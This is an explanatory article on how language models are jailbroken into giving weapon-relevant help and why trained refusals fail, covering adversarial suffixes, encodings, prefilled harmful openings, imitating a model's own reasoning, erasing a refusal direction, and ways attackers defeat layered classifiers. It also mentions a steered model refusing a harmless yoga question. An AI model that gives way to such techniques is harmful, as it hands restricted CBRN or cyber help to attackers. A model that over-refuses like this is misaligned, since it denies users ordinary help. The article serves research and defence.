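# Robustness of Language Models Against Jailbreaks That Extract Weapon-Relevant Knowledge

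## What models are trained to withhold, and what it means for that to be robust

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learned to do this from enormous collections of writing and computer code, and in the process they picked up some knowledge that could help a person make a weapon or break into a computer. Their developers train them to withhold that help by declining restricted requests, a behaviour called *refusal*. A *jailbreak* is an input designed to make a model give help that its safeguards are meant to withhold. A system is robust to jailbreaks to the extent that it keeps withholding that help when someone is trying hard to get it.

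The problem is older than chatbots. Researchers had already found that they could make an image-recognition program mislabel a picture by using an *adversarial perturbation*, a change to an input chosen to alter the output while keeping what the attacker wants from the input. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic wrote that the literature on such attacks went back more than ten years and that it still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production. Developers have since made jailbreaks much harder to find, but not impossible, and much of the current debate is about how difficult finding one needs to be.

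### How the knowledge gets in, and why it stays

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every fragment that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the fragment that did come next becomes slightly more probable. Over trillions of repetitions, the parameters come to encode a great deal about whatever the text describes, because information about virology, for example, helps predict the next line of a virology paper. A model can learn much of what a weapon-maker would want to know without being trained on a weapons manual, because that information is also in textbooks, journal articles and laboratory protocols. It can also combine pieces from many of these sources into an answer that appears in none. Developers filter the text beforehand,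 but a filter wide enough to catch every relevant passage would also remove much ordinary biology.

After pretraining, a model continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency in *post-training*. They assemble acceptable and restricted requests, then either supply the responses they want or have the model write several responses for a grader to score. They then adjust the model's parameters to make the approved responses more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its September model, lists the training examples used for biology: synthetic requests, requests from real users, and partly synthetic requests that start from threat scenarios. OpenAI also trained the model on attempted jailbreaks. A trained model need not refuse a request entirely. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has used what it calls safe-completions, where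 the model tries to answer the harmless part of a request and leave out the rest.

This procedure trains the model to withhold its virology knowledge without deleting it. The training signal depends only on the model's replies to requests in the training set, and the easiest way to satisfy it is to change when the model uses that knowledge. Deleting the knowledge entirely would also make the model less useful to medical students whose permitted questions draw on the same facts.

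Tests on a single model with different safeguards support this. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, tested several variants of OpenAI's November model, all built on the same checkpoint. Four of them scored between about 59% and 62% on a test of practical virology where the expert baseline is 21.6%. SecureBio excluded refused questions, so the scores measure what the model can do when it answers, which barely differed between variants. Refusals also complicated OpenAI's own measurement. On sixty questions about hands-on laboratory know-how, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, or 90.00% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. Because of the refusals, its real ability is known only to lie somewhere in that range.

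A trained refusal limits access to knowledge that is still in the model, and small changes to a request can get past the refusal.

### What developers restrict

The main restricted category is CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), which covers both the weapons and the knowledge behind them. Developers also restrict some help with cyberattacks. In a clear example from Anthropic, a model may give a recipe for mustard but not for mustard gas.

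Most cases are less clear-cut because the knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. A researcher developing a vaccine and a person trying to grow a pathogen may need help with the same failed experiment. For ordinary users, OpenAI restricts help that would make some dual-use laboratory work easier, including troubleshooting for certain virus experiments and advice on scaling up restricted processes. In cybersecurity, it restricts large-scale automated searches for software flaws and the chaining of several flaws into one attack, although defenders do both as well. Proof-of-concept exploits, small programs showing that a flaw is real, help security teams decide what to repair first. GPT-6 Astra completed 92% of requests for them under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders, but its standard safeguards reduced that to 2.4%.

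Every restriction of this kind produces some *false positives*, harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. A developer could get a perfect safety score by making a model refuse all questions about biology, so a refusal rate means little without the refusal rate on harmless questions. BioTIER, a SecureBio test, mixes high-risk, dual-use and benign prompts for this reason. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, an earlier OpenAI model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones, while the best systems refused over 90% of the high-risk prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol leaned towards usefulness, which weakened its refusal of high-risk prompts.

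### The attacker OpenAI has in mind

How much a leak matters depends on who is asking and what else they need. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI expected its coming models to create a risk of "novice uplift". *Uplift* is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools, and novices here are people with little or no scientific training. The company soon began treating products as if they could provide such uplift. For ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a browser and run code, OpenAI turned on the corresponding safeguards while conceding that it lacked definitive evidence of the danger. How much uplift models provide is a contested empirical question.

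OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, defines two levels of biological and chemical capability. A model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice pursue a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering cycle without a human. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology and chemistry. At that level, OpenAI expects the bottleneck to be tacit knowledge gained from lab work and the ability to work out why an experiment failed.

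A novice who extracts one good answer still has most of the work ahead. OpenAI hypothesises that the novice will need repeated help troubleshooting specific problems as they arise over many steps. The company says it is therefore less worried about a single response getting past one layer of defence. It looks instead for persistent probing, and relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction".

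Suppose a project needs twenty useful answers and a jailbreak works one time in four. The user has to send about eighty requests, and each of the roughly sixty failures gives the developer a chance to notice the account. With a jailbreak that works every time, the user sends only twenty requests and none fail. This is why developers worry most about the *universal jailbreak*, one technique that works across a wide range of restricted requests. A *narrow jailbreak* unlocks one specific behaviour and little else. The threshold for calling a jailbreak universal differs between studies. Anthropic required detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions in a bug-bounty programme for invited testers, and to all eight in a later public demonstration.

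The reasoning is sensible for novices, though it is a hypothesis about how they would work, and it applies less well to other attackers. An expert may need only one missing idea. In cybersecurity, an attacker can reuse a single working exploit against every machine with the same flaw. OpenAI also tracks task-specific failures in this area that enable a consequential step towards severe harm. It is concerned, too, about users who split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces across several sessions or accounts.

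### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and retraining

Jailbreaks disguise a restricted request by changing how it is written, placing it in a misleading context, hiding it in other material or spreading it over several messages. In each case the user is the attacker and wants something the developer has decided to withhold.

*Prompt injection*, unlike jailbreaking, usually harms the model's user. An attacker hides instructions in third-party content, such as a web page or an email, that a model reads while working for someone else. The model may then leak the user's files or make a payment the user never asked for. This is possible because a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. OpenAI calls this kind of attack "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the developer's or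 system's instructions, which is close to jailbreaking. Scores for indirect injection and jailbreaking should still be kept separate. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, but that figure is not evidence about whether it would help someone with a pathogen.

A jailbreak works through the input and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas retraining changes them. Someone who can change the parameters can train the model further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. The developer cannot prevent this with an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. A closed model's parameters stay on the developer's servers, so outsiders can retrain it only through a service the developer offers.

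### Average traffic and the worst input

Suppose that h(x) is the probability that an input x obtains restricted help. Two quite different numbers then describe how often a system fails:

- Average-case failure is the mean of h(x) over ordinary traffic.
- Worst-case failure is the largest h(x) among all the inputs an attacker could find within a given budget.

Robustness in this field means worst-case performance, because people who want restricted help keep using the prompts that work rather than sampling them at random. A system that fails on one message in a million has a very low average failure rate, but it is not robust if that message is a template anyone can copy.

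A model can be far less robust to prompts selected to jailbreak it than to a broader set of harmful requests. OpenAI scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.943 out of 1 for safe responses to severe biology requests drawn from user traffic, red teaming and synthetic data. The same model refused only 10.3% of a set of severe biology prompts that OpenAI collected from automated attackers built to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Both results are for the model alone, without production filters. OpenAI notes that the low figure is expected, since the prompts were selected to beat models of that generation, and that it does not describe real traffic. Both points are right, but attackers also select the prompts that work.

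A worst-case claim has to state how many attempts the attacker is allowed, because an attacker with unlimited tries may get lucky. In its adaptive tests, OpenAI counts a defence as successful against n attempts only if all n fail. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that the defence holds is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, the defence holds 99% of the time against one attempt and about 37% of the time against a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who learns from each reply will succeed more often than the formula predicts, and one who repeats a failed approach will succeed less often.

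An attacker's resources can also include time, money, computing power and inside information. OpenAI concedes that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any deep-learning model, and says it aims to make finding one take "considerable time and effort". On this view, robustness is the amount of resources an attacker needs to find a jailbreak, and any figure for it is an estimate until someone has tried to find one with less.

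*Red teaming* is the practice of paying or inviting people to break a system so that its weaknesses can be fixed. A *static test* replays a fixed set of attacks, which makes it easy to run and repeat, but a model may have learned to resist those attacks and few others. An *adaptive test* comes closer to the worst case because the attacker can adjust to the model's responses. It still finds only the worst input that these attackers could find in the time they had, so a better search might succeed even if theirs failed.

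### What counts as a success

The usual summary of such tests is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that obtain the restricted help, as judged by a stated grader. The rate depends heavily on the grader's standard. Suppose an attacker sends a hundred disguised requests and two graders read the same replies. The lenient grader counts anything except a refusal as a success for the attacker, while the strict one counts only complete and correct answers.

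| Reply | Number | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 60 | Failure | Failure |
| Agreement, then general textbook material | 25 | Success | Failure |
| Some correct specifics, with gaps or errors | 10 | Success | Failure |
| Complete and correct answer | 5 | Success | Success |
| **Attack success rate** | **100** | **40%** | **5%** |

Both scores are valid. The lenient score gives developers early warning that refusals are slipping, and the strict score is closer to what an attacker could use. The strict score may still overstate the model's robustness, because a user who gets a partial answer can ask a follow-up question. The result also depends on whether the score counts attempts or questions. If the hundred attempts were ten tries at each of ten questions, the five complete answers could come from as few as one question or as many as five, so the share of questions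 broken could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

Published tests make this choice in different ways. For a public demonstration in February 2025, Anthropic had Claude compare each reply with one from a model without safeguards, and counted a success if the two shared enough detail. Claude refused to grade in about 1% of cases. BioTIER counts a reply as a refusal if a jury of models judges that it does not substantively answer the question, which is lenient towards the model being tested. Percentages from two different tests can differ by a factor of eight, as they do in the table, even when there is no difference between the models.

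### Layers, and when they multiply

Developers assume that any one safeguard will sometimes fail, so they use several, which security engineers call *defence in depth*. A *safeguard* here is any measure, trained into the model or placed around it, that keeps a user from getting restricted help. OpenAI says it uses trained refusals, classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats.

A *classifier* is a separate, usually smaller, model that labels text as allowed or restricted. An input classifier checks the user's messages, and an output classifier checks the model's replies. Because closely checking everything would be slow and expensive, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and pass them to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether to block the reply. OpenAI also uses *activation probes*, simple classifiers that read the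 model's internal numerical state instead of its text. If a probe detects a worrying pattern, the reply pauses for another check of the content. Account enforcement considers a user's behavior over time, so someone who repeatedly makes requests close to what is restricted may face closer monitoring, tighter restrictions or a ban, even if no single message would have justified it.

The attraction of layers is that their failure rates seem to multiply. Say that three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, all three miss the same attack with probability

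0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one time in a thousand. The general rule, however, uses conditional probabilities. The chance that all three fail is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails *given that the first has*, times the chance that the third fails given that both others have. An attack that has fooled one layer is not a typical attack. Suppose the second layer misses half of the attacks that beat the first, and the third misses 80% of what beats both. Then the total is

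0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04,

forty times worse, although each layer taken alone still misses only 10%. If all three miss exactly the same attacks, the total is 10% and two of the layers add nothing.

Refusal training and text classifiers probably fail on some of the same requests. A refusal-trained model and a text classifier are both language models, often with similar training data, so a disguise that hides a request's meaning from one may hide it from the other. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them. This may make their failures more independent, but measuring how much requires counting how often both fail on the same request. Account enforcement should help more, because it draws on a pattern of behaviour over time and does not depend on understanding any one message.

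Feedback can also keep the protection from separate layers from multiplying. An attacker who must beat three independent layers at once, without feedback and with a one-in-ten chance against each, needs about a thousand tries on average. If the attacker can see which layer blocked an attempt, and the separate solutions still work when combined, it takes about ten tries per layer, or thirty in all. OpenAI gives its outside testers this kind of information so they can find weak points faster than an ordinary user could.

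One layer of safeguards can also hide the failure of another. SecureBio tested whether an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra would help someone evade the safety screening of DNA orders. With the biological classifiers switched off, the variant refused 2.1% of the requests, where earlier pre-release checkpoints had refused all of them. With production safeguards on, the system blocked 100%, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed the problem. The weak refusals would have mattered if someone jailbroke the classifiers or if OpenAI had turned them off for a trusted user. After SecureBio reported its result, OpenAI supplied a new variant, which refused every request on the screening test with the classifiers still off. Refusal training can weaken from one model to the next. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries for that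 release after seeing resistance to jailbreaks regress.

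## Why small changes to a prompt can defeat a trained refusal

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) reported that strings of text found by automated search made several models comply with requests they normally refused, including models not used in the search. Ten years earlier, image recognition researchers had found that a slight change to an image could flip a network's output, and that a change built against one network could also work on another. The image version is simpler and takes only a few lines of arithmetic to explain.

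### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest pixel changes that would make a network mislabel pictures it had labelled correctly. They succeeded with every picture they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of photographs, changes too faint to see made the network label every picture an ostrich. The direction of the change mattered much more than its size. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits barely readable still left about half of them correctly classified, but adversarial changes less than a tenth as large left none correctly classified.

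Some of these images also caused errors in networks they were not built for. Two digit-recognition networks of different sizes made no errors on the original training images, but one misread 7% of the images built against the other, and the other misread 20%. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only multiplication and addition. Take a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and answers yes if the total is positive:

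score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Say it has 1,000 inputs, every weight has a size of 0.1 (some positive, some negative), and a certain picture scores +2. An attacker may move each input by no more than 0.03. The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one, so each move takes 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003 off the score. One such move is negligible, but a thousand of them take off

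1,000 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 3,

and the score falls from +2 to −1. The answer is now no, although no input has moved by more than 0.03.

In general, the shift is ε × m × n, where ε is the largest permitted move, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. An image has so many inputs that even a tiny ε can produce a large shift. Random noise shifts the score far less because its moves mostly cancel out. If each of the thousand moves had a random direction, the score would typically shift by about 0.003 × √1,000, or roughly 0.1, which is thirty times less. An attacker therefore needs to know which direction to move each input.

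Deep networks are not linear, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the *gradient*, which measures how much the network's error would grow for a small increase in each input. Changing every pixel in the direction indicated by the gradient raised the error rate to 99.9% for a simple digit classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network. They attributed transfer to the same cause, since networks trained on the same task tend to learn similar weights, and a change that causes errors in one therefore tends to cause errors in another.

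*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured networks along adversarial directions and found them unusually non-linear, the opposite of what the linear explanation predicts. That explanation still shows how many small changes can add up to a large one, but it does not fully account for how deep networks behave. Theorists are still studying the question even for images, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

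### From pixels to words

A language model reads text as *tokens*, fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each one into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. An attacker with access to the model's parameters can calculate which way to change those numbers to weaken a refusal. But while a pixel's value can change by 0.03, a small change to an embedding almost never produces the embedding of another token, so the attacker usually can't type the result into a prompt. The attacker has to swap whole tokens instead, and a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of twenty tokens.

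An attacker can change a prompt more visibly than an image. Researchers kept image perturbations small so that a person would not notice them. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and nobody needs to be deceived, so the added text can be long or look like nonsense. A change to a prompt is "small" if it changes little of what the user is asking for.

In June 2023, a month before the suffix result, it was still unclear how much the discreteness of text protected language models. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that existing automated text attacks were too weak to break trained models reliably. They also used brute force to find adversarial inputs that those attacks had missed, so a failed attack was poor evidence of safety. Perturbing the image easily broke models that accepted images as well as text. They conjectured that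 a better search over text might achieve the same control, and the 2023 suffixes gave this considerable support.

This explains how someone can find a harmful input, but not what fails in a trained refusal. Researchers have since proposed four main diagnoses.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways safety training can fail. *Competing objectives* arise because a model learns to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse. A prompt can make these goals conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing very unlikely text. *Mismatched generalisation* arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse.

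"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested 30 jailbreak techniques on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 requests taken or adapted from the developers' own red teaming, with the replies labelled by hand. GPT-4 answered 3% of the unaltered requests. Adding instructions that conflicted with refusing raised this to 25%, and reversing those instructions lowered it to zero, so the content of the instructions mattered, not just the extra text.

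Comparing a weaker model with a stronger one provides evidence for mismatched generalisation. When Wei and colleagues wrote the requests in a standard computer encoding, GPT-4 complied with 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mostly because it could not read the encoding, and 91% of its replies were too confused to classify. The more capable model was less safe here because it had learned to read the encoding but not to refuse requests written in it.

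On each model, at least one technique worked for every one of the 32 requests. Claude v1.3 resisted all the role-play attacks, probably because Anthropic had trained against them, but other attacks still worked on it. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not solve the problem and might widen the gap between capabilities and safeguards. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter cannot block requests written in an encoding it cannot read.

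In these experiments, Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' training data or parameters, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. They also graded leniently, counting any on-topic reply as a success even if it was inaccurate.

### Refusal in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, located the weakness in the reply. Because a model writes one token at a time, the probability of a harmful reply is

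P(reply) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token).

Training can reduce this product to zero by reducing only the first factor to zero. A model trained this way passes every ordinary test, but once something gets it past the opening, it continues much as it would have before safety training.

Refusals had very uniform openings. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to a set of 330 harmful instructions. When Qi and colleagues forced the version of Llama-2 without safety training to start its replies with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful replies dropped from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. A few opening words had nearly the same effect as safety training because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

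"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" compared models with and without refusal training, token by token along harmful answers, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small after that. This is probably because people don't normally write training examples that begin to give harmful help and then refuse, and a model that always refuses at once is never penalized for what it would have written later.

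If this diagnosis is right, teaching a model to recover should help. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further, with 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal:

| Test | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffixes, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
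| Adversarial suffixes, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The repair reduced general usefulness only slightly. The opening is clearly a large part of this model's weakness, but suffixes still worked almost one time in five after the repair, so they must also exploit something else.

Later work on open models supports and refines the diagnosis. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method over the whole reply, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. Developers can therefore train models to suppress unsafe text deeper into a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm grows clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, although the signal shows up mainly at the special tokens that mark the start of a reply. The model can keep writing harmful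 text despite this signal.

### One direction inside the model

At each step of its calculation a language model holds an internal state of thousands of numbers. A *direction* is a particular pattern across those numbers, and the state can match the pattern strongly or weakly, which gives a single score. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked whether one such score governs refusal. They ran models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the internal states for each group and subtracted:

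r = average state on harmful instructions − average state on harmless ones.

They repeated this at different layers and positions and kept the candidate direction that affected refusal most cleanly. In all 13 open-weight chat models they studied, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, erasing the direction stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B, a small model from Google, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

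Erasing the refusal direction barely changed the models' general knowledge. Llama-3 70B scored 79.9% on a broad knowledge test before the change and 79.8% after it. This fits the view that refusal training restricts access to knowledge without deleting it.

Arditi and colleagues also measured how an adversarial suffix changes the refusal score. They ran a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, on 128 harmful instructions in three versions: unaltered, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The score was high for the unaltered instructions and stayed high with the random string, but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial suffix. The parts of the network that contributed most to the score also shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix.

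If refusal depends heavily on one score, an attacker only has to lower that score below the point where the model refuses, not change the model's whole treatment of the request. A string of meaningless tokens could do this if their effects add up, as in the classifier with 1,000 inputs. But Arditi and colleagues tested one suffix on one small model, and they warn that their results may not extend to larger proprietary systems. They are also unsure what the direction they identified represents, since it might stand for "harm" or "danger" and only indirectly for refusal.

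Researchers have since found that a single direction poorly describes how a model represents refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) measured 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. A single direction can therefore still control refusal quite well, and researchers continue to use one. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, extracted refusal directions from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B by the same subtraction.

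### Role confusion

The most recent of the four diagnoses concerns where text comes from. A chatbot receives a single stream of text, in which special tags mark each part as the developer's instructions, the user's messages, web pages or the model's own earlier reasoning. These tags determine how much authority each part has. A model should follow a user's instructions, treat a web page as information, and act on conclusions it has already reached in its own reasoning.

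Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the source of a text mainly by its style and largely ignore the tags around it. To test this, they wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each kind of tag and trained a probe on the model's activations to tell which tag surrounded a passage. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag.

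The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% when they removed every tag and 85% when they relabelled the whole conversation as the user's text. The model internally represented text that sounded like reasoning in much the same way whatever its label. In four open models, text written in a user's style kept a 76–88% probability of being the user's even when it was tagged as tool output.

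Unaltered requests and standard jailbreaks got past the refusals of six OpenAI models at most 4% of the time. When Ye and colleagues added text that imitated a model's own reasoning, success exceeded 80% on three of the models and ranged from 17% to 52% on the GPT-5 family. When they had another model rewrite the added text to keep the argument but remove the characteristic phrasing, average success fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones (60% versus 63%), so the effect is hard to attribute to persuasion.

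Across 626 attempts, the success rate also rose with the probe's reading, from 9% where the inserted text registered least as reasoning to 90% where it registered most. Of the four diagnoses, this one has the strongest evidence that it can predict which attempts will work, because the probe's reading is available before the model starts writing.

It does not quite prove the mechanism. Rewriting a text changes many things, some of which may affect compliance in ways that don't depend on the model's representation of the source. Ye and colleagues could run their probes only on open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They also restrict the theory to attacks that imitate a more trusted source, so it may not cover, for example, a jailbreak that hides a request in an unusual format.

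### Where the diagnoses agree and compete

All four describe refusals that depend on a shortcut. Training taught the models to respond to familiar wording, to control only the opening of a reply, to raise one internal score, or to judge who is speaking by style. On ordinary traffic, these shortcuts nearly always produce the same result as the intended behavior, so attackers look for inputs where the results differ.

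Several of the findings fit together. Wei and colleagues had already argued that once a reply begins to comply, pretraining makes the model much more likely to continue complying, which is the mechanism behind the shallow refusals Qi and colleagues describe. Arditi and colleagues measured their refusal direction just before the model chooses its opening words, which strongly affect whether the rest of the reply complies.

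These explanations differ on whether the model still represents the request as harmful. On the simplest reading of mismatched generalisation, an unfamiliar format hides the harm, so the model can interpret the request but nothing marks it as one to refuse. Zhao and colleagues, however, found jailbreaks that suppressed refusal while the internal sign of harm remained. Both may happen, with different jailbreaks. The difference matters for defence because an activation probe can catch a harmful request that the model fails to refuse only if the model still represents the harm internally.

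Studies also differ on whether jailbreaks suppress refusal or succeed without suppressing it. Arditi and colleagues saw a suffix suppress the refusal score. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that in small open models a compliant opening works mainly through the ordinary tendency to continue a text, and that no single direction or component controls the outcome. These findings need not conflict, because the two studies tested different attacks on different models. But if jailbreaks defeat refusals through different mechanisms, a repair aimed at one mechanism will not fix the others. Qi's results are consistent with this, since training for recovery nearly eliminated one attack, but suffixes still succeeded almost a fifth of the time.

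The explanations also imply different remedies. If Qi is right, safety training needs to shape more of the reply than its opening, and if Wei is right, it needs to be as broad as the model's abilities. Ye and colleagues doubt that more examples of attacks will be enough, because they think models that resist by recognising known attacks will keep failing against new ones. They think the lasting solution is a model whose internal state reliably distinguishes one source of text from another.

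### Training against the worst input

Developers can also try to train against attacks in general, without settling which diagnosis is right. The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it for images:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- θ is the model's parameters, which the developer controls.
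- x is an input and y the correct output for it. D is the distribution that such pairs come from, and E is the average over it.
- δ is the attacker's change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y.

In the formula, the attacker chooses the permitted change to each input that does the most damage (the inner maximum). The developer chooses the parameters that minimize this worst-case damage on average (the outer minimum). In *adversarial training*, the developer alternates between attacking the current model and training it on the attacks that worked.

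The inner search is manageable for images. S can be "move each pixel by at most ε", and the attacker can follow the gradient to increase the loss. Mądry and colleagues started this search from 100,000 random points around the same picture and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, so a single run gave a fair estimate of the true worst case. Their best network for handwritten digits stayed above 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, but accuracy was only 46% for small colour photographs. The method was therefore far from a complete solution even for images, the setting that suited it best.

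For a language model, x is a restricted request, y is a refusal, and x + δ is another way of making the same request. Nobody can write down S, the set of allowed changes, because it would have to contain every paraphrase, translation, encoding and fictional setting that preserves what the user wants, and no measure of distance picks these out. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that adversarial research on language models is making no progress, includes this among its main criticisms. It argues that the problems have become harder to define, as well as to solve and evaluate.

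Searching for attacks also takes a lot of compute. Tokens are discrete, so the search can't move between them in small steps and needs many trials to find each attack. Training also needs new attacks as the model changes. A common shortcut is to perturb the embeddings instead of the words, which allows small steps guided by a gradient. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that this makes the search fast enough to run throughout training. However, users can't type perturbed embeddings, so developers have to hope that the protection carries over to text prompts.

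The shortcut does not always transfer well. *SecPO* (2026) tested six versions of it on Llama-3.1-8B as a defence against prompt injection, and none did better than training on a fixed set of written attacks. In one version, doubling the length of the inner search lowered the attack success rate from 3.3% to 2.2%, but it also lowered the model's score on a demanding knowledge test from 45.2% to 25.9%.

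Even with a better inner search, the formula would still average only over the requests in the training set. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarially trained models still fail on simple rewordings and translations, and attributes this to training data that covers too little of the language people use. Adversarial training was meant to fix mismatched generalisation, but it also suffers from it. The paper's method generates more varied requests and attacks those as well, which improved robustness over earlier methods. OpenAI's training of GPT-6 Astra on attempted jailbreaks faces the same two difficulties on a much larger scale.

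### Which diagnoses still hold in 2026

Mismatched generalisation has held up best as an explanation. The failures that Hu and colleagues describe support it, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks a model resists individually can succeed in combination. GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results on prompts that OpenAI had selected to beat earlier models are also consistent with it, though they could have other explanations. The competing-objectives explanation is harder to test in closed models. The conflict between objectives should persist as long as developers train the same parameters both to help and to refuse, though the kind of partial answers OpenAI now trains for may reduce it.

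Shallow refusal still appears in open models with standard training. Anthropic reported a related weakness in closed models in its 2025 safety document for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, where supplying the start of a harmful reply was "sometimes effective". Current models often reason at length before they answer, which probably makes refusal depend less on the first words of the reply and more on the reasoning. The single refusal direction is still a useful approximation in open models, but outsiders cannot check whether it holds in closed ones.

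Ye and colleagues ran their experiments on role confusion in late 2025. In a June 2026 write-up, they reported that the leading closed models could now mostly resist imitations of their own reasoning. They suspect that these models have learned to disregard reasoning that sounds wrong, without getting any better at telling where text comes from. If so, the defence may also lead a model to stop acting on its own reasoning, which would make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model will do.

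It is unclear whether the 2023 suffixes still work. In June, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had ever successfully addressed that class of attack. He pointed to its classifiers as relevant work, though these don't strengthen the model's trained refusal.

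## What a jailbroken model gives its user

A jailbreak may get past a model's refusal without giving the user anything useful. To be useful, the reply has to be correct and specific, and the user has to be able to act on it. Jailbreak researchers paid little attention to this at first, and many early studies counted any reply that was not a refusal as a successful attack.

### Compliance without help

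One group of researchers reported that translating forbidden questions into a little-used language worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and printed the opening of a reply that seemed to begin instructions for a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and found that the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

They then built StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden questions with an automated grader. The grader is a language model that decides whether a reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, with both ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

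score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

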